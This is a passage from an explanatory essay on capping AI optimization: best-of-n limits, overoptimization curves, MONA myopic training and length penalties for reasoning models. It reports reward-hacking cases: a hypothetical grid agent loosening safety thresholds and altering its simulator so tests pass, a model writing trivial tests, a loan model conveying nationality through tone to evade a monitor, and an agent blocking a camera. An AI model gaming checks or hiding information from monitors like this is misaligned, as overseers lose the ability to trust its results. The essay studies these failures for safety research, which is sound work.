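These figures are an extrapolation, and progress could slow down or speed up. Ho and colleagues measured the computation used to train models, so their estimate applies most directly to a cap on training. The last two columns also depend on an agent's search for plans improving at the same rate, which it may not. Ho and colleagues add that the rate might depend on how much computation developers use, though they didn't have enough data to test this.

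Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Three years at the central rate would add 0.9 units, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

To keep a cap equally strict, regulators or developers would have to cut it each year to a third of its previous level at the slower rate, or to a sixth at the faster one. A company that did this alone would give up improvements that its competitors kept.

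Commercial pressure could favour models that search or models that rely on stored heuristics, depending on which costs matter most to developers. A smaller model needs less memory, and a limit on size may favour a compact search program over a large store of heuristics. Pressure to reduce the electricity and processor time used for each answer favours stored heuristics instead. For a popular model, extra training can easily reduce total compute. If 10²⁴ more training operations save 10¹⁴ operations per answer, the savings match the extra training after ten billion answers, and more of the search then takes place during training. Both kinds of saving make a model more efficient, but only the pressure to reduce size gives developers a reason to prefer a model that searches, and even that model could be a satisficer rather than a maximizer.

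## Capping the breadth and depth of search

A fixed cap on computation allows more search whenever chips or algorithms improve. Developers can avoid this by capping the search itself, either its breadth (how many candidates a system compares) or its depth (how many steps ahead it looks).

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n is one of the simplest searches a language model can run. The model writes n answers to the same question, a proxy scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The developer chooses n, so the cap is easy to set and enforce. Effort rises roughly in proportion to n.

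Best-of-n also moves the system away from the base model by an amount that developers can calculate in advance. Rank all the base model's possible answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so positions near u become n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. The average of ln u for the best of n answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

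ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.2 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Wahi credits Beirami and colleagues with proving that the formula is a general upper bound. The true figure is lower when many answers are identical. A model that gives only two different answers, each half the time, can't move more than 0.69 nats however large n is. Wahi adds that the bound grows only logarithmically with n but has no ceiling.

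A cap on n also protects against rare exploits, though it does little about common ones. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n that the base model wrote, so each answer is at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. With a cap of 16, an exploit that the base model writes once in a million answers will be returned at most 16 times in a million. But if the base model writes an exploit once in 20 answers and the proxy gives it the top score, best-of-16 returns it 56% of the time.

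### How much selection is too much

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of n on quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, so that they could score as many answers as they liked. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, picked answers with the proxies, and checked the picks against the large model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve they fitted for the gain in true reward from best-of-n was

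d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
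| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 16.0 | 0 |

On a curve like this, a cap works well and doesn't have to be precise. Stopping at 16 answers gives 90% of the maximum gain for about a ninth of the effort needed to reach that maximum. Allowing 1,000 answers, nearly seven times the best number, loses only 5% of the maximum gain.

The right cap depends heavily on β, however. A cap of 148 answers is best if β is 0.25, but if β is 0.5, the gain peaks at about six answers and falls to zero by 148. At 1,000 answers, a system with the higher β does worse than the base model would with no selection. The proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

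Wahi reports that, in more recent work, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe four patterns in true reward as search at the time of answering increases. True reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. In a simple case Wahi gives, the proxy scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the error does no harm and developers have no quality reason to cap n.

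A cap can do harm if true reward falls and then rises as the search widens. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are exploits, with a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 0. One answer in 1,000 is excellent and scores 1 on both measures. The rest score 0.5 on both. A single answer is worth 0.48 on average. Best-of-16 often finds an exploit and seldom finds an excellent answer, so its average falls to 0.23. Best-of-1,000 finds an excellent answer 63% of the time and averages 0.63. A cap of 16 is therefore worse than no search or a much wider one, because exploits are more common than excellent answers and the search tends to find them first.

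### When capability itself is the danger

Best-of-n with a reward model can produce a bad answer, but seldom a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when optimizing a proxy would lead to disaster. They consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome of the agent's actions.

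Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of failure. The first is acting without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an untrained network's rating of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume the second kind is much worse, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

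Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold. Let t be the threshold, and let b be the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the attainability of outcomes. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest value for any outcome. The proxy must then carry at least

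D(t‖b)/a

bits, where D(t‖b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b. Dividing by a makes the requirement much larger. The designer can't name one safe outcome and stop there, because it may turn out to be impossible. The proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can probably reach one of them.

With t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits. That would fit on a memory stick, but people would have to make at least four billion comparisons to supply it, because saying which of two answers is better gives at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues describe a far larger requirement for an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might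 take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns a blackout in one city is bad would then learn nothing about a blackout in the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little, because if similar outcomes are equally attainable, a group is no more attainable than any one of its members. This holds if the members are either all possible or all impossible. But if a group has 1,000 members, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible, there is a 63% chance that at least one is possible. The required information then falls by a factor of more than 600. The result is therefore strongest where safe outcomes are very rare and similar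 outcomes become impossible together.

Under these conditions, an agent is dangerous because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Random changes to the code would probably never get past review, but a highly capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. There would be fewer outages, but the risk of a huge blackout would rise.

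### Goldilocks' Law

If too much capability is harmful, less of it may be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this and call it Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and choose among them at random. They then let the agent shift its choices to maximize

s · (average proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting choices),

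where s is the optimization pressure. At s = 0 the agent chooses at random, and a larger s lets it pursue the proxy harder. The theorem covers any limit on information, however tight. Some proxy within that limit, at some level of pressure, gives a better average result than the best uninformed policy. The only further condition is that the starting policies must sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses the rate at which true reward changes as pressure first rises from zero. This rate equals the average covariance between proxy value and true value among the starting policies. Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy that makes it positive by multiplying the true reward by a fraction η and adding independent random noise. The covariance is then η times the variance of the true values, so a little pressure must increase true reward.

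The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If two policies look equally good in advance but are worth 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01. With η at 0.1, true reward initially rises by 0.001 per unit of pressure, so a pressure of 0.1 adds about 0.0001. The improvement is also measured from a low baseline, represented by the robot lying on the floor.

Goldilocks' Law proves that a useful level of pressure exists, but it gives a designer no way to find the best one. It also doesn't guarantee that the designer's existing proxy will work. If the proxy tends to score worse policies higher from the start, the covariance is negative and even slight pressure does harm. A designer can check for this by asking people to judge a sample of ordinary outputs and comparing their judgements with the proxy's scores. This check shows whether the first step is likely to help, but not how many further steps are safe.

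### Looking less far ahead

Depth raises a similar problem, because an agent that looks further ahead relies more on predictions that may be wrong. Suppose an agent's model of the world predicts each step correctly 95% of the time. A ten-step prediction is then entirely correct about 60% of the time, and a 50-step prediction about 8% of the time. An agent that compares thousands of 50-step plans will tend to pick one that looks good because of a mistake in the model.

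Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) why planning fewer steps ahead can give better results when the planner's model is inaccurate. Planners usually control depth with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and ten for γ = 0.9. Jiang and colleagues showed that a shorter horizon reduces the number of different policies that planning can produce, so the planner is less likely to pick one that fits only the noise in its data. More data makes the model more accurate, so the best horizon becomes longer.

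This argument is about errors in the agent's model of the world. An agent with a perfect model can still exploit a flawed reward, and may do so more effectively because its predictions are accurate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a short horizon to address that problem.

### Training over one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that only works by combining at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the reward for its current action plus the rewards it can expect later. The agent can therefore learn to take an early step that earns little because it makes a later exploit possible.

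MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) adjusts each action only according to its own reward, so later rewards can't reinforce the earlier steps that led to them. Because a purely short-sighted agent would be useless for long tasks, an overseer adds an approval reward based on how useful each action seems for the future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

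The cap thus limits how far ahead training optimizes, and the agent can still think for any length of time. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments and compared it with ordinary training that used the same rewards.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at such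 problems for training to improve it much. They warn that this prompt may have affected what it learned.

The second environment was a set of invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but whether the applicant had money left after expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

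The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the income was $61,468 and the expenses were $61,113. The model's summary for the Welsh applicant described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for the English applicant warned of very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score stayed the same, at about the best level possible without using nationality.

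The monitor itself made little difference. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent could cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole. Each step reduced its reward by 0.01, a small effort penalty. The second box was worth 1, so the penalty would have prevented cheating only if cheating took more than 100 extra steps. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but an agent trained with a one-step horizon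 did not.

The researchers also varied the horizon in this environment. With an accurate overseer, a horizon of one step was enough to solve the task. After they added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but too long a horizon still led it to cheat. Even with large errors, some horizons in between gave good performance without cheating. This matches the pattern Goldilocks' Law predicts, with depth in place of pressure. But Farquhar and colleagues could find the right range because they were using a toy grid and knew what cheating looked like in it.

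### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. In the coding task, for example, the model could ignore the problem and write a program that recognizes each expected test and prints the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can spot single-step exploits more easily than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

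How much the cap restricts an agent therefore depends on what counts as a step. If the coding model wrote its tests and its program together and received one reward for both, the two-step exploit would become a single step. An agent that works for a day before anyone assesses the result could carry out an elaborate scheme under a one-step limit.

The overseer's approval also has to come from judging the plan, not its results. Farquhar and colleagues tried the alternative on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the success of that decision served as approval for the summary. Cheating soon returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality.

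An agent trained with MONA still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action. It may also have learned to plan during its earlier training on text, and MONA doesn't remove that ability. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of short-sighted training because a model could learn to optimize within its own context.

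### Finding the peak without the true reward

A designer would need to know the true reward to draw the curves for best-of-n or Goldilocks' Law, and anyone who knew it would not need a proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can measure how heavy-tailed a proxy's errors are, because nobody can specify the true goal precisely enough. The paper recommends stopping early to leave a safety margin, or using a model too small to optimize further, but a designer who doesn't know where the true reward peaks can't tell how wide a margin to leave.

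In ordinary use, the problem is less severe. A company can try n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and ask people to judge a few hundred answers at each level. If the judgements get worse after 16, it can set the cap there. This works only for faults that are frequent and that people can recognize. If 300 answers contain no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and a much rarer fault could be the one that matters.

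### When training absorbs the search

A cap on search becomes less effective if training teaches a model to produce directly what it used to find by searching, a process called distillation. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the neural network of the Go program AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves that the program's own search preferred. The improved network then guided a better search, whose moves became the next training target. Without looking ahead at all, the finished network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an earlier program that had used search to beat the European champion. The full program, with search, reached 5,185, so distillation had kept much of the benefit of search, though far from all of it.

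The same thing can happen with best-of-n. Suppose developers never compare more than 16 answers at a time, but train the model on the winners. If the training works perfectly, a single answer from the new model scores as well on the proxy as the best of 16 from the original model. After a second round it matches the best of 256, and after five rounds the best of 16⁵, or about a million.

No one has exceeded the cap at any point, but the model is now about 12.9 nats from where it started instead of 1.8, and in the table's example the gain in true reward has fallen from 0.90 to 0.37. An exploit that gets the top proxy score has gone from one in a million of the model's answers to about 65% of them. Real training copies the winners imperfectly, so it would take more rounds, but it would move the model in the same direction. Wahi likewise notes that training can make behaviour that was extremely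 unlikely in the base model easy to reach and reuse.

Developers can guard against this by limiting the total divergence from the original model, however many rounds of training they run. A limit of 1.8 nats would have stopped the process after one round. As with any KL limit, when rewards are heavy-tailed, the model can still behave in extreme ways while diverging very little from the original.

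Depth can build up in the same way. Suppose a chess program looks only one move ahead and rates each resulting position from a table. If it updates the table after every search, the ratings soon reflect what happens two moves ahead, then three, and eventually the whole game. Ordinary reinforcement learning similarly passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA works because it prevents this, and judging a summary by its eventual results allows it again.

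Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the related question of when a model is safe after its training ends. Nobody has yet answered this. Developers usually stop training and release a model that no longer changes. Such a model isn't explicitly maximizing a reward when people use it, but it may behave as if it were.

### Why Google DeepMind prefers selective limits

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) doubt that satisficers and quantilizers improve safety enough to justify the lost capability, because this kind of limit "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". The agent would search less on every task, including those where its proxy objective was sound.

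They don't support this forecast with a measurement. In the best-of-n example, a cap of 16 answers gave up only a tenth of the possible gain, so a uniform limit can sacrifice little performance if the benefits of search level off early. It sacrifices much more when good answers are rare and the proxy is reliable. Suppose a model finds a correct mathematical proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a program checks every step. A cap of 16 attempts gives it a 1.6% chance of success, while 1,000 attempts give it 63%. If the checker has no flaws, the extra attempts don't risk rewarding a false proof.

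Developers could therefore set different caps for different tasks, allowing wide searches where a checker is reliable and only narrow ones where the score is a reward model's rough estimate of what people like. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. People could safely trust the program with a strategy nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, a strategy nobody understands might be brilliant, or it might just exploit the flaw.

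Shah and colleagues see more promise in limiting the horizon of training, as MONA does. Limiting the horizon doesn't reduce how well an agent performs within it, and the overseer's approval can make up for some of the lost foresight. Approval may also be easier to give than it sounds, since a programmer can often recognize that a test covers an important unusual case they couldn't have thought of themselves. Shah and colleagues' paper and the MONA paper aren't independent, since both come from Google DeepMind and share several authors.

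Selective limits also reduce performance. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's, because the overseer wouldn't have seen its value beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues judged in January 2025 that AI systems at the time couldn't do enough harm to justify that loss, and recommended better monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't reliably assess. Shah and colleagues note that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems, and name MONA as the exception. MONA's tests with language models had only two steps per task.

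## Token budgets and length penalties in reasoning models

Developers already limit how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. Training a model only to reach correct answers does not encourage brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that such a model earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it writes 50 tokens or 2,000.

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) argue that shorter reasoning saves money, reduces users' waiting time and lowers carbon emissions. They add that a company whose models reason at great length might have to run its service at a loss to match a competitor. None of these reasons concerns mildness, so length limits are an imperfect test of the safety proposal. Developers tune the limits to keep accuracy high and test them mostly on maths problems, where no answer can score higher than "correct" and there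 is seldom an extreme plan to avoid.

### Budgets, effort settings and target lengths

The simplest limit is a maximum token budget, at which the software stops the model whether or not it has answered. Arora and Zanette tried budgets from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and scored unfinished answers as 0. This crude method seemed to work better than two ways of training the model on examples of short correct answers.

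A token budget can also make a model fail after it has found the correct answer. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a budget of 8,192 tokens and examined the responses that hit the limit. In 23.2% of them, the model had already written the correct answer in its reasoning. On average, about 61% of the text in those cases came after that point, and most of it was spent rechecking the answer.

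Developers can also apply a budget during training, so that the model learns to finish in time. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares a hard cutoff with a softer version, in which the penalty starts below the cutoff and grows as the answer approaches it. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a harsher rule. An answer that exceeds the limit gets a reward of −1, lower than the reward for a wrong answer, so a model close to the limit does better to guess than to keep working.

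The effort settings that some developers offer don't guarantee any particular length, so a user who needs a firm limit still has to set a token budget.

Another option is to train a model to follow a length stated in its prompt. One method, L1, has two versions, one that aims for the exact length and one that treats it as a maximum. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both with the original seven-billion-parameter model on five sets of maths problems. Average length fell from 8,283 tokens to about 3,260, and average accuracy from 64.2% to 59.0%. Accuracy fell further on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, from 52.3% for the original model to 43.5% for the exact-length version.

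The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for predicting what shoppers will search for next, warns that a model rewarded for approaching an exact length can also fill the space with repetition. The report argues this from the form of the reward and doesn't measure it. It concludes that a model should lose reward for exceeding the length it needs, but not for falling short of it.

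### How a length penalty changes the reward

A length penalty makes each token reduce the reward, so the model itself has to balance accuracy against length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the simplest form. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer of L tokens earns

1 − γL,

where γ is the price of one token. It plays the same part as λ did for energy.

With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and zero after 10,000. Training may discourage careful reasoning well below 10,000 tokens. Suppose 8,000 tokens of reasoning would solve a hard problem 40% of the time. The expected reward is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. A guess after 100 tokens that is right only 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.099, so training favours the guess.

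Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each answer with other correct answers to the same problem. A wrong answer still earns 0, while a correct one earns

1 − α · f(L), where f(L) = σ((L − mean)/standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers the model has just given to that problem. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The designer chooses α, which must be at least 0 and below 1.

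The table compares the two rewards for γ = 0.0001 and α = 0.2. Correct answers average 1,000 tokens (standard deviation 300) on the easy problem and 10,000 tokens (standard deviation 3,000) on the hard one.

| Correct answer | Linear reward | Arora and Zanette's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, 700 tokens | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Easy problem, 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard problem, 7,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.95 |
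| Hard problem, 10,000 tokens | 0 | 0.90 |
| Hard problem, 13,000 tokens | −0.30 | 0.85 |

With the second reward, a correct answer of any length earns more than 0.8, which is always more than a wrong answer earns. Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, a model that maximizes this reward is as accurate as one trained without the penalty. The proof assumes that the model can learn any pattern of answers and that every problem has a correct answer. An answer counts as correct if it passes the check, so the guarantee would also cover an exploit that passes.

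This reward sets no fixed limit on effort, so the model can use ten times as many tokens on a problem that needs them without losing any reward. Both formulas also apply no length penalty to wrong answers, so a long failed search is penalized no more than a short one. That makes sense for developers who want to protect accuracy, but a penalty meant to discourage searching would have to count failed searches too.

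Arora and Zanette trained two models on 3,200 maths problems, with eight answers per problem at every step. With α at 0.1, the larger model's reasoning on a standard set of maths problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, the penalty reduced token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on the AIME, compared with training without a penalty. The largest value, 0.4, shortened the answers so quickly that accuracy fell more, probably because the model had no time to adapt.

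The training algorithm can also cancel the designer's choice of α. Many algorithms rescale the rewards for each problem by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose every answer to a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so after rescaling the shortest answer gets

(α/2)/(α/√12) = √3,

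whatever α is. A penalty that looks tiny on paper then pushes as hard as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left it out of their method.

### Adjusting the penalty to the difficulty

Training usually reinforces an answer according to how much better it did than the model's other answers to the same problem. Peng and colleagues show that, in this setup, a linear penalty weakens the reward for success on hard problems. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, each correct answer takes 8,000 tokens and γ is 0.00005 per token, so a correct answer earns 0.6 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.15 and each correct answer beats it by 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. If all eight are correct, each one earns the average with or without the penalty.

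Difficulty-aware penalties try to correct this by charging less when the model often fails. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, describe one called ALP, whose reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · L · max(p, 1/G).

Here G is the number of answers to the problem, p is the fraction that are correct, and β sets the overall strength of the penalty. With eight answers, the penalty per token is seven times as large when seven are correct as when only one is. Unlike the two earlier formulas, ALP also penalizes the length of wrong answers.

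In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with a budget. Their penalty applies only in a zone just below the maximum length. For example, with a maximum of 16,000 tokens and a zone of 4,000, an answer of 12,000 tokens loses nothing, while one of 14,000 is halfway through the zone and loses 0.5. If the answer is correct, they multiply the penalty by the fraction of the model's attempts at that problem that are correct. On a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts, a correct answer of 14,000 tokens therefore loses only about 0.06. An answer that reaches the maximum unfinished always gets the full penalty, because otherwise the model could use up its whole budget on hard problems with almost no penalty.

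Peng and colleagues' method compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the penalty by the fraction of answers that are correct. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average length across four tests from 4,522 tokens to 3,095, while accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%. A linear penalty on the same model reduced the average to 2,981 tokens but lowered accuracy to 68.3%.

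The linear penalty reduced accuracy on both hard and easy problems. Accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5% on the 2025 AIME and from 86.9% to 77.2% on grade-school problems, where the average answer shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. Peng and colleagues had expected the penalty to be too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, but it was strong enough to remove useful reasoning from easy problems as well.

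All these adjustments treat a high success rate as a sign that the problem is easy. If the model has found an exploit, they can reduce the reward for honest work. For example, suppose ALP scores eight answers with β set to 0.00005. One honest answer succeeds after 8,000 tokens and the other seven fail, so the honest answer's reward is 0.95. If five of those seven instead pass the check with a 500-token exploit, the success rate rises from one in eight to six in eight, which makes the penalty per token six times as strong. The honest answer's reward then falls to 0.70, while each exploit gets 0.98.

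### When the penalty removes the reasoning

A length penalty did encourage a shortcut in the shopping system, where no program can check whether a predicted search is right. The RecGPT team scored predictions partly by having a language model judge their quality, and compared several reward designs from the same starting point. Training for quality alone raised the average quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%, but it also increased the median reasoning length from 52 to 62 tokens.

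The team then tried subtracting a fixed length penalty from the reward for every answer, good or bad. At first this seemed to work, with quality at 72.8% and a median of 6 tokens. But as training continued, the share of outputs with any explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%. Quality dropped to 64.8%, below its level before training, and 10.5% of outputs were outright failures.

The judge rated the expression of these predictions at 0.81, up from 0.76 after training for quality alone. But its ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.39 for how well the shopper's behaviour supported the predictions, and from 0.74 to 0.40 for their logic. The model had learned to write short phrases that looked like searches without working out what the shopper was likely to want.

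Subtracting the penalty allowed brevity to make up for poor quality. If each token cost 0.002, for instance, a prediction with quality 0.732 and 62 tokens of reasoning would earn 0.608, less than one with quality 0.648 and no reasoning. The team's final design prevents this trade by multiplying instead of subtracting:

reward = Q · e^(−λC),

where Q is quality and C is the fraction by which the reasoning exceeds a budget set for that input. The penalty applies only to predictions that are already good enough, and a further rule prevents a clearly worse prediction from earning more than a better one. With this design, quality reached 78.6% and the median length was 14 tokens, with explicit reasoning in 98.5% of outputs.

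The budget works like a satisficer's threshold for length, because reasoning already within the budget earns nothing more for being shorter. But the model still maximizes Q, which is a proxy. The report acknowledges that if the measure of quality is weak, a length reward "will simply make the model exploit that signal more efficiently". The same kind of judge contributed to both the training reward and the reported scores, so the rise to 78.6% may overstate how much the predictions improved.

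*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that applying the length penalty only to correct answers can also make training more stable, though it leaves the reason as an open question. The shopping experiment suggests part of the explanation. When wrong answers are also penalized for length, a model that is likely to fail can improve its score by failing quickly.

### Less optimization, or the same result for less

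The L1 models lost some accuracy, as a mildly optimizing model would, but only because their budgets were tight. The methods that researchers consider improvements lose little or no accuracy.

Li and colleagues divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measure how much each step raises the model's own probability of giving the correct answer. If a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer to the same problem, they spread a penalty over its steps, with most of it on the steps that helped least. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of maths problems, with the 2024 AIME shown separately.

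| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,775 | 47.7% | 26.7% |
| Rewards for useful steps, no length penalty | 5,726 | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Same fixed penalty on every step | 2,250 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Penalty for excess length, spread evenly | 4,676 | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Penalty for excess length, mostly on the least useful steps | 3,486 | 53.4% | 33.9% |

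Penalizing the least useful steps cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 without changing average accuracy, although accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 25.4% to 23.3%. The fixed penalty on every step produced the shortest answers, but the model was less accurate on both AIME tests than before training. Most of the improvement over the original model came from the rest of the training, since the version without a length penalty reached 52.5%.

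The final model got more answers right than the original while writing about a third as much text, so it had become better at optimizing in the usual sense.

Much of the text these methods remove is repetition. Chang and colleagues found that, across four models, nearly 45% of the reasoning came after the sentence where the model first stated its final answer. In one model's answers to 500 maths problems, the first complete answer matched the final one about 96% of the time. Wrong answers had as much repetition as right ones. Training two models with a penalty only on text after the first statement of the final answer shortened their reasoning by more than half and raised accuracy. Part of the accuracy gain may come from answers no longer hitting the length limit.

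A length penalty stops this repeated checking, which resembles the way the paperclip agent keeps recounting its ten paperclips. But the model's extra checks almost never changed its answer, whereas recounting slightly raises the paperclip agent's expected score.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with several length penalties at different strengths, and tested them on maths and, in one case, programming. In many comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. One model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME when it averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when it was trained without a length penalty and averaged more than 12,000. Another model did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

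The curve looks like the one for best-of-n, where true reward rises and then falls as the search widens, but the cause is different. Nohara and colleagues asked each model every question many times and recorded its most frequent answer. As the reasoning grew longer, the most frequent answer was right on more problems, even where the average accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. The other answers became more scattered.

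A length penalty that seems to improve a model may make it less accurate when an operator samples many answers and takes the most common one. Suppose a model with short reasoning solves one problem in nine of ten attempts and another in three of ten, and gives the same wrong answer to the second problem more often than the correct one. Its single answers are right 60% of the time, but a vote gets only the first problem right. With longer reasoning, it might solve the two problems in six and five of ten attempts, with the wrong answers scattered. Single answers are then right only 55% of the time, but a vote gets both problems right.

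Models trained to be brief can stay brief in new situations. The models in *Correct, Concise and Complete* were trained only on maths, but they also wrote shorter answers to questions about science, common sense, programming and long documents, with little loss of accuracy. Pardinas and colleagues trained their model with a budget of 16,000 tokens and tested it with 32,000. It still wrote 30% to 50% less than the original model and did better on four tests. A limit in training can therefore shape behaviour after developers relax it, which the safety proposal requires.

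Training a model to reason briefly may not make it act with restraint, because a short chain of thought can end in an extreme plan. A fairer test would use tasks where more drastic action keeps raising the score. For example, researchers could let an agent buy unlimited computing time to make a result slightly more certain, and see whether a model trained to reason briefly buys less than one that wasn't.

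### Whether effort changes misbehaviour

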